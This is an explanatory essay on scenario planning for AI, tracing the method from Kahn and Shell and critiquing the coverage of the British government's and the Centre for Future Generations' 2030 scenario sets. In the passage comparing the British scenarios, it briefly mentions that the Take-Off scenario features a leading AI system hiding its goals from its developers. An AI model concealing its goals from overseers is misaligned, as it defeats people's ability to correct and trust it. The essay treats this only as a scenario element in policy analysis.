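# Scenario planning for AI: building neglected futures and whether exercises improve preparedness

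## What scenario planning is and why it is applied to AI

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future by working through several versions of it instead of planning only for the most likely one. American strategists developed it during the Cold War, Shell brought it into business around 1970, and governments, research groups and AI companies now use it to think about artificial intelligence. In a typical exercise, a team writes a few short accounts of what the world might look like in, say, 2030, then asks how well a law or a budget would work in each.

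A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, written to explore or to prepare, without claiming that events will probably go that way. The strategist Herman Kahn described it in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios meant to be used together. A single-path scenario is one detailed storyline, often dated month by month; the best-known example is AI 2027, a 2025 account of very fast AI progress. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) uses "scenario development" for producing the stories and "scenario planning" for the whole study around them, and counts 23 variations of technique for producing the stories alone.

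### One question, answered as a forecast and as scenarios

One question about AI's future is how long a software task it will be able to finish on its own by 2030, judged by the time a human expert would need. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task each new model can finish at a stated success rate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel asked in April and May 2026 when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, said 2028, and the general public said 2037.

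In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined jobs that take hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work generally. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they think the evidence does not rule out any of the four.

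A big advantage of the forecast is that it can be proved wrong. The same panel also predicted the length of the longest task that any model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median predictions were between three and four hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within weeks, then, it was clear that the panel had probably underestimated progress. The OECD scenarios can't be proved wrong this way, because almost any level of AI capability in 2030 would fall within or between the four futures they describe. A scenario set therefore has to be judged by whether the people who work through it end up better prepared than they would have been without it.

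### Deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, as they are for an insurer, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely its various outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters.

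AI arguably has all three. On how the system works, Hobbs and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute about whether models will keep improving as developers add computing power and data, or reach a limit because they rely so heavily on memorised patterns. On the odds, the panel above shows a nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public. On values, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

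The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, goes further, saying that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems a little strong, because METR's measurements did narrow the range for 2026, though they did not settle who will control the strongest systems in 2030 or what employers will do with them.

An incomplete list of outcomes is a problem for scenario planners too, because a set of four or five scenarios only helps if one of them resembles the real future. A set's coverage is the share of possible combinations of outcomes that it includes. A neglected scenario is a plausible and consequential future that existing sets omit or barely develop.

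### Three types of scenario

People use the word "scenario" for quite different things. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort them by the question the user wants answered:

- **Predictive:** what will happen? A projection of computing power to 2030, with a high and a low variant, belongs here.
- **Explorative:** what can happen? The four OECD futures are of this type.
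- **Normative:** how can a specific target be reached? The author fixes the desired end and works back to the steps that lead there.

They concede that Kahn would have refused to use the word "scenario" for the predictive kind. Practitioners use it that way anyway, which is one reason readers often mistake explorative scenarios for predictions.

Most AI scenario sets for policymakers are explorative. Their builders start from critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose course nobody knows, such as the pace of AI progress. They turn each one into an axis, a scale between two contrasting outcomes, and combine positions on the axes into stories. A user can then run a stress test, checking how a plan performs in each one. The user hopes to find a robust option, one that does acceptably in most or all of the scenarios even if it is best in none. The user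 may also agree in advance on signposts, observable events that show which scenario is approaching and prompt a review of the plan.

### From Cold War strategy to government foresight

Historians usually trace the method to Kahn's time at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advised the military. He studied war, above all nuclear war, which had almost no real cases to examine, so he used scenarios as artificial case histories. They also made analysts deal with details they could skip in an abstract argument. Critics told Kahn that only a paranoid mind would dream up such crises, and that stories so far from reality could mislead. He answered that planners have to care about how things go wrong, and that nobody can be sure a story departs from a reality that has not happened yet. He also warned against considering only the most plausible or conventional situations,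 since history regularly produces events that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

A parallel school grew up in France around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to attach probabilities to their scenarios, while the French focused on what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both traditions but required only that a scenario be plausible.

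Shell turned to scenarios because forecasts had disappointed it. In 1965 it introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead, and in the same year it assigned Ted Newland, a veteran employee in London, to think about the future. Pierre Wack, who later led the work with Newland, made an early attempt at Shell's French subsidiary. He built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that they were little use because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. Management's reaction to a later set for the whole company amounted to "So what!", even though the set was logically consistent and covered a wide range of futures.

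Wack's team then looked at what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves, for example, would start to shrink within the decade, so Iran would have reason to raise prices instead of output. By 1973 the scenarios included a price spiral, and the oil embargo came months later. The episode made the method famous but doesn't necessarily show that it works, and Wilkinson and Kupers are themselves a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive. They cite a US government report's estimate that 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

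Consultants helped spread the practice. SRI's *Scenario planning* lists the oil company ARCO and the chemical company DuPont among the users of SRI's version. So many techniques developed that *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeated another writer's description of them as "methodological chaos". Governments also set up foresight teams, including those at the Government Office for Science and the OECD that now write about AI.

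### How the method reached AI

Early work on the future of AI was mostly about forecasting. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the field, listed scenario analysis under "auxiliary techniques", outside the two main families of statistical and judgmental methods.

The following year, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to write plausible histories of the coming years and then attack the weak points in each other's, for example by asking whether the US government would really stand by at that moment. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) turned this into a routine in which participants would draft, criticise and revise a story until objections to its realism died down. The organisers hoped to reduce bias by covering more of the possible futures, but acknowledged that they had no systematic way of choosing which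 ones to write. Daniel Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge soon from his own contribution, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce a vignette from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

In 2023, the Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for AI in 2030, which it published in April 2025. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) looked beyond the usual experts by analysing short stories written by 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers about how generative AI might harm the news within five years.

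Games developed alongside written scenarios. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) singled out scenario role-play as an important tool for exploring AI futures, and that conclusion led to the game Intelligence Rising. A related format is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which participants talk or play through their response to an unfolding scenario.

Several sets of AI scenarios appeared in 2025 and 2026. AI 2027 was published in April 2025. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives each of its scenarios two endings. One of the scenarios is a plateau in which AI "runs out of steam". The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) presents four futures for work in 2030. The OECD published four scenarios in February 2026, and the British government published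 a revised set of five that June.

### Why forecasts seemed insufficient

Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, makes the fullest argument for applying scenario planning to AI. It argues that experts disagree widely and that their answers change with the wording of the question, so even the average of a large survey is a poor guide. Skilled forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened before, but transformative AI has no precedents. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, predictions only narrowly beat chance, although an analysis of a different set of AI questions was more favorable. A long tournament on existential risks brought experts and forecasters together, but their estimates of the danger from AI did not converge.

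Convergence Analysis concludes that strategists should judge their options across several plausible futures. It adds that studying each unknown on its own misses how the unknowns interact. For example, strategists might not know when human-level AI will arrive or how hard it will be to make such systems safe. Considered separately, a later arrival looks better than an earlier one, and easy safety looks better than hard. But if safety turns out to be easy, an early arrival might be better, since the benefits come sooner.

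Scenario planning still needs forecasting. Few strategies work in every scenario, so someone eventually has to judge which scenarios are more likely. The scenarios also help identify which forecasts would be worth having.

Newer evidence supports the complaint about accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three standard tests. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between surveys a year apart. These errors are all in the same direction, so forecasters can partly correct for them, and the record is less discouraging than plain disagreement would suggest. Sarma and colleagues also find real signal in trends such as the growth of computing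 power.

Their own complaint is that forecasts are not useful enough, because an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns nothing about whether a given policy would change that number. They want planners to prepare for AI as defence ministries prepare for an invasion, because it is plausible and grave, without waiting for agreement on the odds. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice built on prediction can undermine trust when uncertainty is this deep.

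All of this counts against relying on forecasts alone, but it is not yet evidence for using scenarios. Scenario writers know no more about the future than forecasters do, and they make a rough, unstated judgment of probability whenever they leave out a future as implausible, so scenario planning has to be judged on what it achieves.

### Five rungs from talk to performance

An exercise can have five kinds of effect, and it helps to picture them as a ladder.

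1. **It informs discussion.** People talk about futures they would otherwise have passed over.
2. **It changes beliefs.** Participants leave with a different view of what could happen or what would matter.
3. **It changes decisions.** An organisation adopts, drops or alters a plan because of the exercise.
4. **It creates response capabilities.** The organisation becomes able to do something in a crisis that it could not do before, such as shutting down a deployed model.
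5. **It improves performance in a real crisis.** When trouble comes, the organisation copes better than it would have done otherwise.

Preparedness means having the plans, authority, people and resources to respond well, rather than having discussed the problem. Most of it therefore belongs on the upper rungs, but most of the evidence that is easy to gather concerns the lower ones. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first AI scenarios and that demand for them is steady. This is good evidence that the scenarios prompted discussion, but it doesn't show whether any minister made a different decision because of them.

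In the tournament on existential risks, participants had incentives to persuade one another and exchanged millions of words over several months, but the two camps still did not converge on AI. The tournament was a debate about probabilities rather than a scenario exercise, but it suggests that lively discussion does not necessarily mean people have changed their minds.

Even if an exercise changes an official's mind, it may not lead to action. An official who comes to take rapid AI progress seriously may lack the budget or legal power to respond, or may give other dangers higher priority. And when a decision does follow an exercise, the organisation might have made it anyway.

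Decisions then have to become capabilities. Suppose that after a tabletop exercise a government resolves that it must be able to have a dangerous model switched off. The resolution costs nothing. The capability needs a legal power, a named person at the company who will answer at night, engineers who know which systems depend on the model, and at least one trial run. (Rungs can also be skipped: two officials who swap phone numbers at an exercise have gained a small capability without changing their minds about anything.)

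An exercise's effect on performance in a crisis is the hardest to establish, because serious crises are rare and nobody can rerun one without the exercise for comparison. The crisis may also take a form nobody rehearsed. For example, a well-practiced procedure for shutting down one company's model does little good if the trouble comes from copies running on thousands of other people's machines.

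## How a set of AI scenarios is built

After a team has chosen its critical uncertainties and turned them into axes, it discards the combinations that don't make sense and writes up a handful of the rest as stories. Methods differ mainly in how many uncertainties the team keeps and who decides which combinations to discard.

### Four worlds from two axes

The simplest method keeps only two uncertainties. In a guide from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, a team reviews a list of drivers of change, asks which would have the most impact and which are most uncertain, and chooses two. The team draws these as crossed axes, and each of the four corners becomes a scenario. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed and flexibility among the method's advantages. The method is also good for getting a group talking. According to van 't Klooster and van Asselt's *Practicing the Scenario-Axes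 Technique*, its purpose is to align people's differing views of how the future may unfold.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with how ready workers are for it, which gives four scenarios that an official can remember after one meeting. Fast progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if workers are ready and "The Age of Displacement" if they aren't. Slower progress leads to the "Co-Pilot Economy" if workers are ready and "Stalled Progress" if they aren't.

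A square can show only two uncertainties. In the Age of Displacement, one company might control the best AI systems, or thousands of people might run their own copies. The systems might do what their operators want, or they might not. These futures would give a government very different problems, but they all fall in the same corner. Each yes-or-no uncertainty the team leaves out doubles the number of futures in each corner, so leaving out three puts eight in each.

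A lot therefore depends on the choice of axes, as Wack found when he crossed two obvious ones for Shell in France. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a guide for practitioners, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. If the two axes move together, one or two of the corners will be hard to believe. For example, a square that crossed AI progress with spending on AI would need a scenario in which progress is rapid but spending is low.

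Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, review intuitive logics, the broader tradition to which the square belongs. Its basic process usually yields four outline scenarios. Wright and colleagues point out that this process may not produce the futures that often matter most to an organisation, those in which it meets or misses its goals to an extreme degree. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* adds that planners within this tradition interpret the square in two distinct ways.

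### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis lets a team keep as many uncertainties as it likes. The team lists every combination of outcomes and removes those whose outcomes do not fit together. With *n* yes-or-no uncertainties there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, or 32 for five uncertainties and 512 for nine.

The team checks pairs of outcomes rather than assessing all 512 futures one at a time. Nine axes make 36 pairs of axes, each with four possible pairs of outcomes, so 144 judgments cover all 512 combinations. (With five axes this saves no work, since there are 40 pairs of outcomes and only 32 combinations.) Ruling out a pair eliminates the quarter of combinations that contain it. Checking pairs can miss a problem that appears only when three outcomes occur together, so careful teams check some triplets too.

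Scenario builders rule out some pairs of outcomes because the two contradict each other by definition. They rule out others only because the combination is unlikely, which involves an unstated judgment of probability.

Usually, too many combinations still survive to write them all up. Most authors want the final scenarios to be internally consistent and clearly different from one another, according to *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022). *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* identifies two common failures: every scenario stays close to business as usual, or the set is an arbitrary mixture of cautious and extreme ones.

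Researchers have written software to help select the scenarios. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes a tool that searches the surviving combinations for the most diverse small set, while allowing for disagreement about what counts as diverse. The agricultural research organisation CGIAR and its partners used it for food security scenarios. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) also uses optimisation, and aims for sets that are comprehensive as well as diverse and plausible. The British government and the Centre for Future Generations both used morphological analysis for AI, but chose the final scenarios by human judgment.

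### The British government's set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) started from 27 smaller uncertainties, such as how autonomous AI would become and how much countries would cooperate. The team grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use and geopolitics. It gave each one an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI had improved gradually and still worked by "call and response" under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence could set its own goals and improve itself. The office called these axes an "unrealistically binary simplification", but used them to narrow the options and put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

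Clustering also has the drawback of excluding some futures. The high end of the use axis combined AI embedded in daily life with businesses that were open about it and a public that felt good about it, so the axis could not represent a country where everyone uses AI and resents it.

Five axes with two outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose the final five. There are 1,287 ways to pick five scenarios from 13, so the vote mattered a great deal. Voting is an awkward way to get a varied set, because people who vote for scenarios one at a time can end up with five popular ones that resemble each other.

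The office consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government, but worked quickly so that the results could feed into the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It acknowledged that it might have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. It deliberately left out benign futures because the scenarios assume no new action by the British government, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would need such action. The office made this assumption so that officials could test policies against the scenarios.

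In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a revised set with six critical uncertainties. Following comments from peer reviewers, it split an axis that had conflated AI's effect on jobs with how widely people use AI. It also replaced the two extremes of each axis with a scale from 1 to 5. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, far too many to go through by hand, so the scores are probably more useful for describing a scenario than for generating one.

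The office set the ends of each scale according to what it considered plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use. The scores allow rough comparisons between scenarios. For example, adding up the gaps between Slow Burn and Take-Off on all six scales, using the scores in their narratives, gives a difference of 17 points out of a possible 24.

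An annex describes which outcomes tend to go together. Higher capability, for instance, goes with tighter control over access, weaker security and less international cooperation. The office concedes that many of these links could run the other way. Countries that don't cooperate may end up with less secure AI, but a security scare might also push them to cooperate. Links this uncertain can support a scenario but are weak grounds for ruling one out.

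Another annex compares the new scenarios with the old.

| 2026 scenario | Closest earlier scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access raised from 1 to 2; adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability lowered from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | None | New; takes the place of Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
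| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | Safety lowered from 4 to 1; cooperation lowered from 2 to 1 |

Some of these changes are large for scenarios that supposedly continue older ones. Take-Off, which absorbed Unpredictable Advanced AI and its safety score of 1, now describes a leading AI system that hides its goals from its developers. The scores are also rough. The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario's chapter gives it a 3.

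Augmented Growth is the most revealing addition because it reflects a change in what the office wanted the set to contain, and nothing in the combinations required it. In this future, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, but people stay involved in most tasks, allies agree on safety standards and the economy booms. The office had excluded largely favourable futures from the earlier set, and added this one to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

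### The Centre for Future Generations' set

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine by looking at cause and effect. For example, it dropped a global recession as too far upstream, since a recession would matter mainly through its effect on AI investment. Job losses were among the parameters it dropped as too far downstream, because CFG thought they would largely follow from how autonomous AI became.

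The British team made the opposite choice in 2026 and gave job losses their own axis. This let it write two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, with similar AI capabilities but very different outcomes for workers. CFG's nine parameters don't directly cover that difference.

CFG treated each parameter as something that either happens or doesn't, and defined it. Automated AI research, for example, means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. A clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. A multilateral safety agreement must include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but they let someone check later whether the event happened.

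Nine yes-or-no parameters allow 512 combinations. CFG pruned them by looking at pairs and triplets, and gives four examples:

- It ruled out an escalating US-China arms race without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring.
- It ruled out a clear front-runner alongside a narrow American lead over China, unless there was a multilateral agreement. An American company can't be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. (A Chinese company could be the front-runner without any contradiction, but the rule removes that future too.)
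- It dropped futures with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policymakers, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.
- It set aside futures with neither automated research nor a reliable way to make very capable AI share its developers' goals, because the second problem seemed less pressing while AI remained weaker.

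Applied mechanically, the four rules remove 302 of the 512 combinations and leave 210. Only the rule about the front-runner excludes something close to a logical contradiction. The other three are judgments about what is likely or what matters, and people with different views could reasonably have kept the futures they remove.

CFG then grouped what remained into about ten storylines. It started from situations it thought the set had to include, such as intense competition between the United States and China, and asked which other parameters would change what a policymaker should do. If a variation made little difference, CFG merged it into another storyline. This keeps a set readable, but which futures are kept depends on which differences the team considers important.

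Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the plot. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the great powers might settle into a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings.

The published set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has two endings. In Plateau, the leading company bets on one last enormous training run, and the ending depends on the result. If the run disappoints, investors leave and society gets time to adapt to cheap, modestly capable AI. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model openly, and hackers use modified versions to attack businesses and local governments.

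CFG used nine parameters to build the scenarios but introduces them to readers with only two: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. A two-axis square is a reasonable way to present a finished set of scenarios, even though the team found it too limited for building one.

### Who chose, and what the numbers mean

Outside experts had more say over the British selection, since they voted on the shortlist. At CFG, staff pruned and grouped the combinations, and outside experts responded to drafts. The British team included people from industry, who know most about unreleased AI systems but have a commercial interest in how governments see them. CFG excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to avoid that conflict of interest.

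CFG's advisers included members of Convergence Analysis and of the team behind AI 2027. CFG also thanks Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD scenarios, and the 2026 British report cites the OECD paper. Similar futures across these sets are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the builders had worked independently.

Both teams used numbers, mostly to describe scenarios they had already outlined. The Government Office for Science likens the pace of AI adoption to that of electrification in Slow Burn, the internet in Open Frontier and smartphones in Augmented Growth.

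CFG drew curves for the computing power used in the largest training run each year. This computing power first grows 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Takeoff. Each year, CFG multiplies the growth rate by 0.7 in Plateau and 0.9 in Takeoff, so a year later the rates are 1.75 and 3.15. CFG also adjusted the curves to fit the plot. For example, an invasion of Taiwan slows growth.

CFG also estimated scores on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does machine-learning research, where 1 is the score of a strong reference solution. Scores rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. CFG says the differences between the curves matter more than any single point on them. That seems right, because the curves express the scenarios as numbers and so aren't independent evidence for them.

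### How quickly the text aged

The Government Office for Science warned in its first report that parts of it might soon be out of date, and published it more than a year after the date on its cover. At the low end of the report's capability axis, AI would still answer one request at a time in 2030. AI had already passed that level by February 2026. According to METR figures quoted by the office, the best models could by then complete software tasks of about 12 hours with around 50 percent success, up from about four minutes in March 2024.

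The office therefore raised its floor. In Slow Burn, the new scenario of disappointing progress, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but is still limited at producing novel insights. That limit is probably the assumption most likely to be overturned by further surprises.

Parts of CFG's text became outdated before it was finished. One of the original 25 parameters was the American presidential election of November 2024, which was decided partway through the project. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released a model that made the American lead look smaller, and CFG added a new ending to Takeoff in which many developers around the world share the frontier. CFG added this late material during the final reviews, without the structured outside feedback that earlier drafts had received.

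CFG also tells its stories in dated episodes from mid-2025 onwards, so events can quickly prove them wrong. In Plateau, the largest models run short of good data and progress has flattened by late 2026. The jump to 12-hour tasks showed progress continuing instead. Planners can still use the scenario if they move the slowdown to a later year and find a new explanation for it.

The British scenarios focus on conditions in 2030 and don't track individual models, so events are less likely to prove them wrong. But this also makes them less useful to planners trying to recognise which future is approaching. With a dated story, readers can check whether the early events happen as described. AI changes so fast that both kinds of text probably need revising every year or so, but the British set went about three years between versions.

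### The dispute over probabilities

Neither team attached probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science put them outside the scope of its report. CFG considered including them but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that might lead there rather than dwell on which was more likely. A planner who sees "10 percent" beside a scenario might skip it.

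Planners in the intuitive-logics tradition, like Shell's, consider only whether a future is plausible. Wright and colleagues contrast this tradition with two others, the French *La Prospective* and probabilistic modified trends, in which planners look for the most probable scenarios.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that probabilities are inappropriate for unique events. The economist G. L. S. Shackle objected to them in 1949 because decision makers never have a complete list of possible futures. Probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so anyone who has listed five futures and thinks of a sixth must take its probability from the first five. Shackle proposed asking instead how surprising each future would be, so that adding a sixth needn't affect anyone's view of the others.

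Gigerenzer's objection seems too strong for narrow questions about AI, such as forecasts of task length, which can be checked against METR's measurements. It is more convincing for whole scenarios, especially the British ones. These overlap and can turn into one another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. They also assume that the British government does nothing new before 2030, which the Government Office for Science itself called implausible, so a probability for Take-Off would apply to a world that the office doesn't expect.

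One reason to give scenarios probabilities is that a detailed story feels more likely than it is. If a scenario needs five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the whole sequence has about a 33 percent chance, but a reader who has just pictured every step will tend to guess higher. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that using several scenarios at least presents different chains of events.

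Readers also assign their own probabilities to scenarios. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department said the question for the health system was now how to deploy advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may well be right, but the department effectively gave the two slow-progress scenarios a probability low enough to ignore, without stating a number that others could challenge.

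Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki make a similar argument for openness in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*. Their method represents each uncertainty as a bell curve, even when it has no natural unit, and accounts for correlations between uncertainties. It then picks scenarios along the directions in which the possible futures vary most. Analysts estimate how strongly two outcomes are linked instead of ruling that they can't coexist, and others can test that estimate. The method needs only a few numerical judgments, but a bell curve is a questionable way to represent something like a treaty, which either exists or doesn't.

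A sensible compromise would be to assign probabilities to the components of each scenario but not to the scenario as a whole. CFG's definitions would need little change for this. Forecasters could estimate the chance that AI agents will triple the speed of AI research by 2028, or that 20 governments will sign a binding agreement, and update their estimates as evidence arrives. A health official who wanted to drop the slow-progress scenarios could then check how likely forecasters think slow progress is, and could still decide that an unlikely future was bad enough to plan for.

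## Which AI futures are left out, and why

A team that picks five scenarios from thousands of combinations leaves out nearly all of them. This may not matter much if the omissions are scattered, but if they follow a pattern, a plan can pass every stress test without being tried against a whole class of futures. Readers can check the British scenarios from 2026 for patterns because the Government Office for Science scored each one from 1 to 5 on six scales.

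### Gaps in the British set

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Distribution measures how widely companies, countries and the public share access to the best systems. A high security score means that AI is safe, and a high displacement score means that it mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

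The five scenarios cover 0.03 percent of the 15,625 possible combinations, but no set short enough to read could do much better. It is fairer to compare two scales at a time, counting 1 and 2 as low, 4 and 5 as high, and leaving out the 3s. Each pair of scales then has four combinations, such as high capability with low security, which makes 60 across the 15 pairs. The British set includes 34 of these and misses 26. (With the annex's score of 2 for Slow Burn's distribution, it would include 37.) It is mathematically possible to include all 60 with six scenarios, although some of the six would make little sense.

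The most serious gaps concern very capable AI. Only the Take-Off scenario has a capability score above 3, and in it the AI is insecure, a few actors control it, businesses adopt it fast and countries barely cooperate. None of the five scenarios includes AI this capable that is secure, widely available, little used or subject to an international agreement.

Each scenario has one score on each scale, so a set with only one scenario at top capability was bound to leave out other combinations. The Government Office for Science could have written more than one, as it did in its first set, where three of the five scenarios scored 4 or 5 for capability. One of them, Unpredictable Advanced AI, combined top capability with very wide access and limited use. Another, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, combined it with a safety score of 4.

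On the five scales that the two sets roughly share, the first set includes 24 of 40 pairs and the second 23, so the revision covers different pairs but not more of them. The office added a highly cooperative future, which the first set lacked, but lost most of the variety at the top of the capability scale. The comparison is only approximate because the office also redefined the scales.

The office expects higher capability to bring tighter control, weaker security and more rivalry, which explains some of the narrowing. But it departed from such expectations when it had a plausible explanation. Its annex says that people tend to trust insecure AI less and give it less autonomy, which limits job losses. Yet the Take-Off scenario combines the lowest security score with high adoption and the highest displacement score, because the AI hides its goals and governments are racing each other. The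 annex also says that very capable AI might push countries to cooperate, and the office could have built a second high-capability scenario on that.

High displacement also appears only with minimal cooperation, in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and the annex doesn't directly explain why. Capability alone doesn't explain it, because Augmented Growth has the same capability score as Transformation Economy and the highest possible cooperation score. A finance ministry that wanted to test an international tax on AI profits would find no scenario that combines mass unemployment with governments willing to negotiate the tax.

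The office acknowledges one of the gaps. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but says adoption could lag behind capability if access were tightly restricted or if laws, organisations and public attitudes continued to hinder it. Job losses might then stay low even with very capable AI. This future is important for a labour ministry, but the report covers it in a paragraph among its limitations instead of in a scenario.

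Two more omissions come from conditions the office sets for its scenarios. In all five, neither regulation nor a public backlash stops companies from adopting AI. In the high-adoption scenarios, Britain also keeps its access to foreign models. Take-Off comes closest to breaking this condition, because the public gets systems about six months behind the best ones, but no scenario cuts Britain off completely.

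### Where the scales begin and end

A scenario set can also miss futures because its scales cover too narrow a range or start at the wrong point. Even at the lowest level of the British capability scale, AI in 2030 supports scientific discovery, although it cannot drive a breakthrough on its own.

In October 2026, less than four months after the office published this, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximately optimal solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In early November, a research system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's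 *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

In mathematics, then, the 2030 AI in Slow Burn and Open Frontier is less capable than the AI of 2026. The rest of the floor may still be right, since AI in 2030 could still struggle with open-ended work or fail to retain what it learns on the job. Software can check a proof, and the office already expected AI to beat experts in some fields where software can check the answers, though it mentions mathematics among them only from the middle of the scale upwards. The office could correct the floor by limiting its claim about breakthroughs to fields where software can't check the answers.

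In other respects, the lowest score is too high. It still involves further progress, so the set includes no future in which progress stops.

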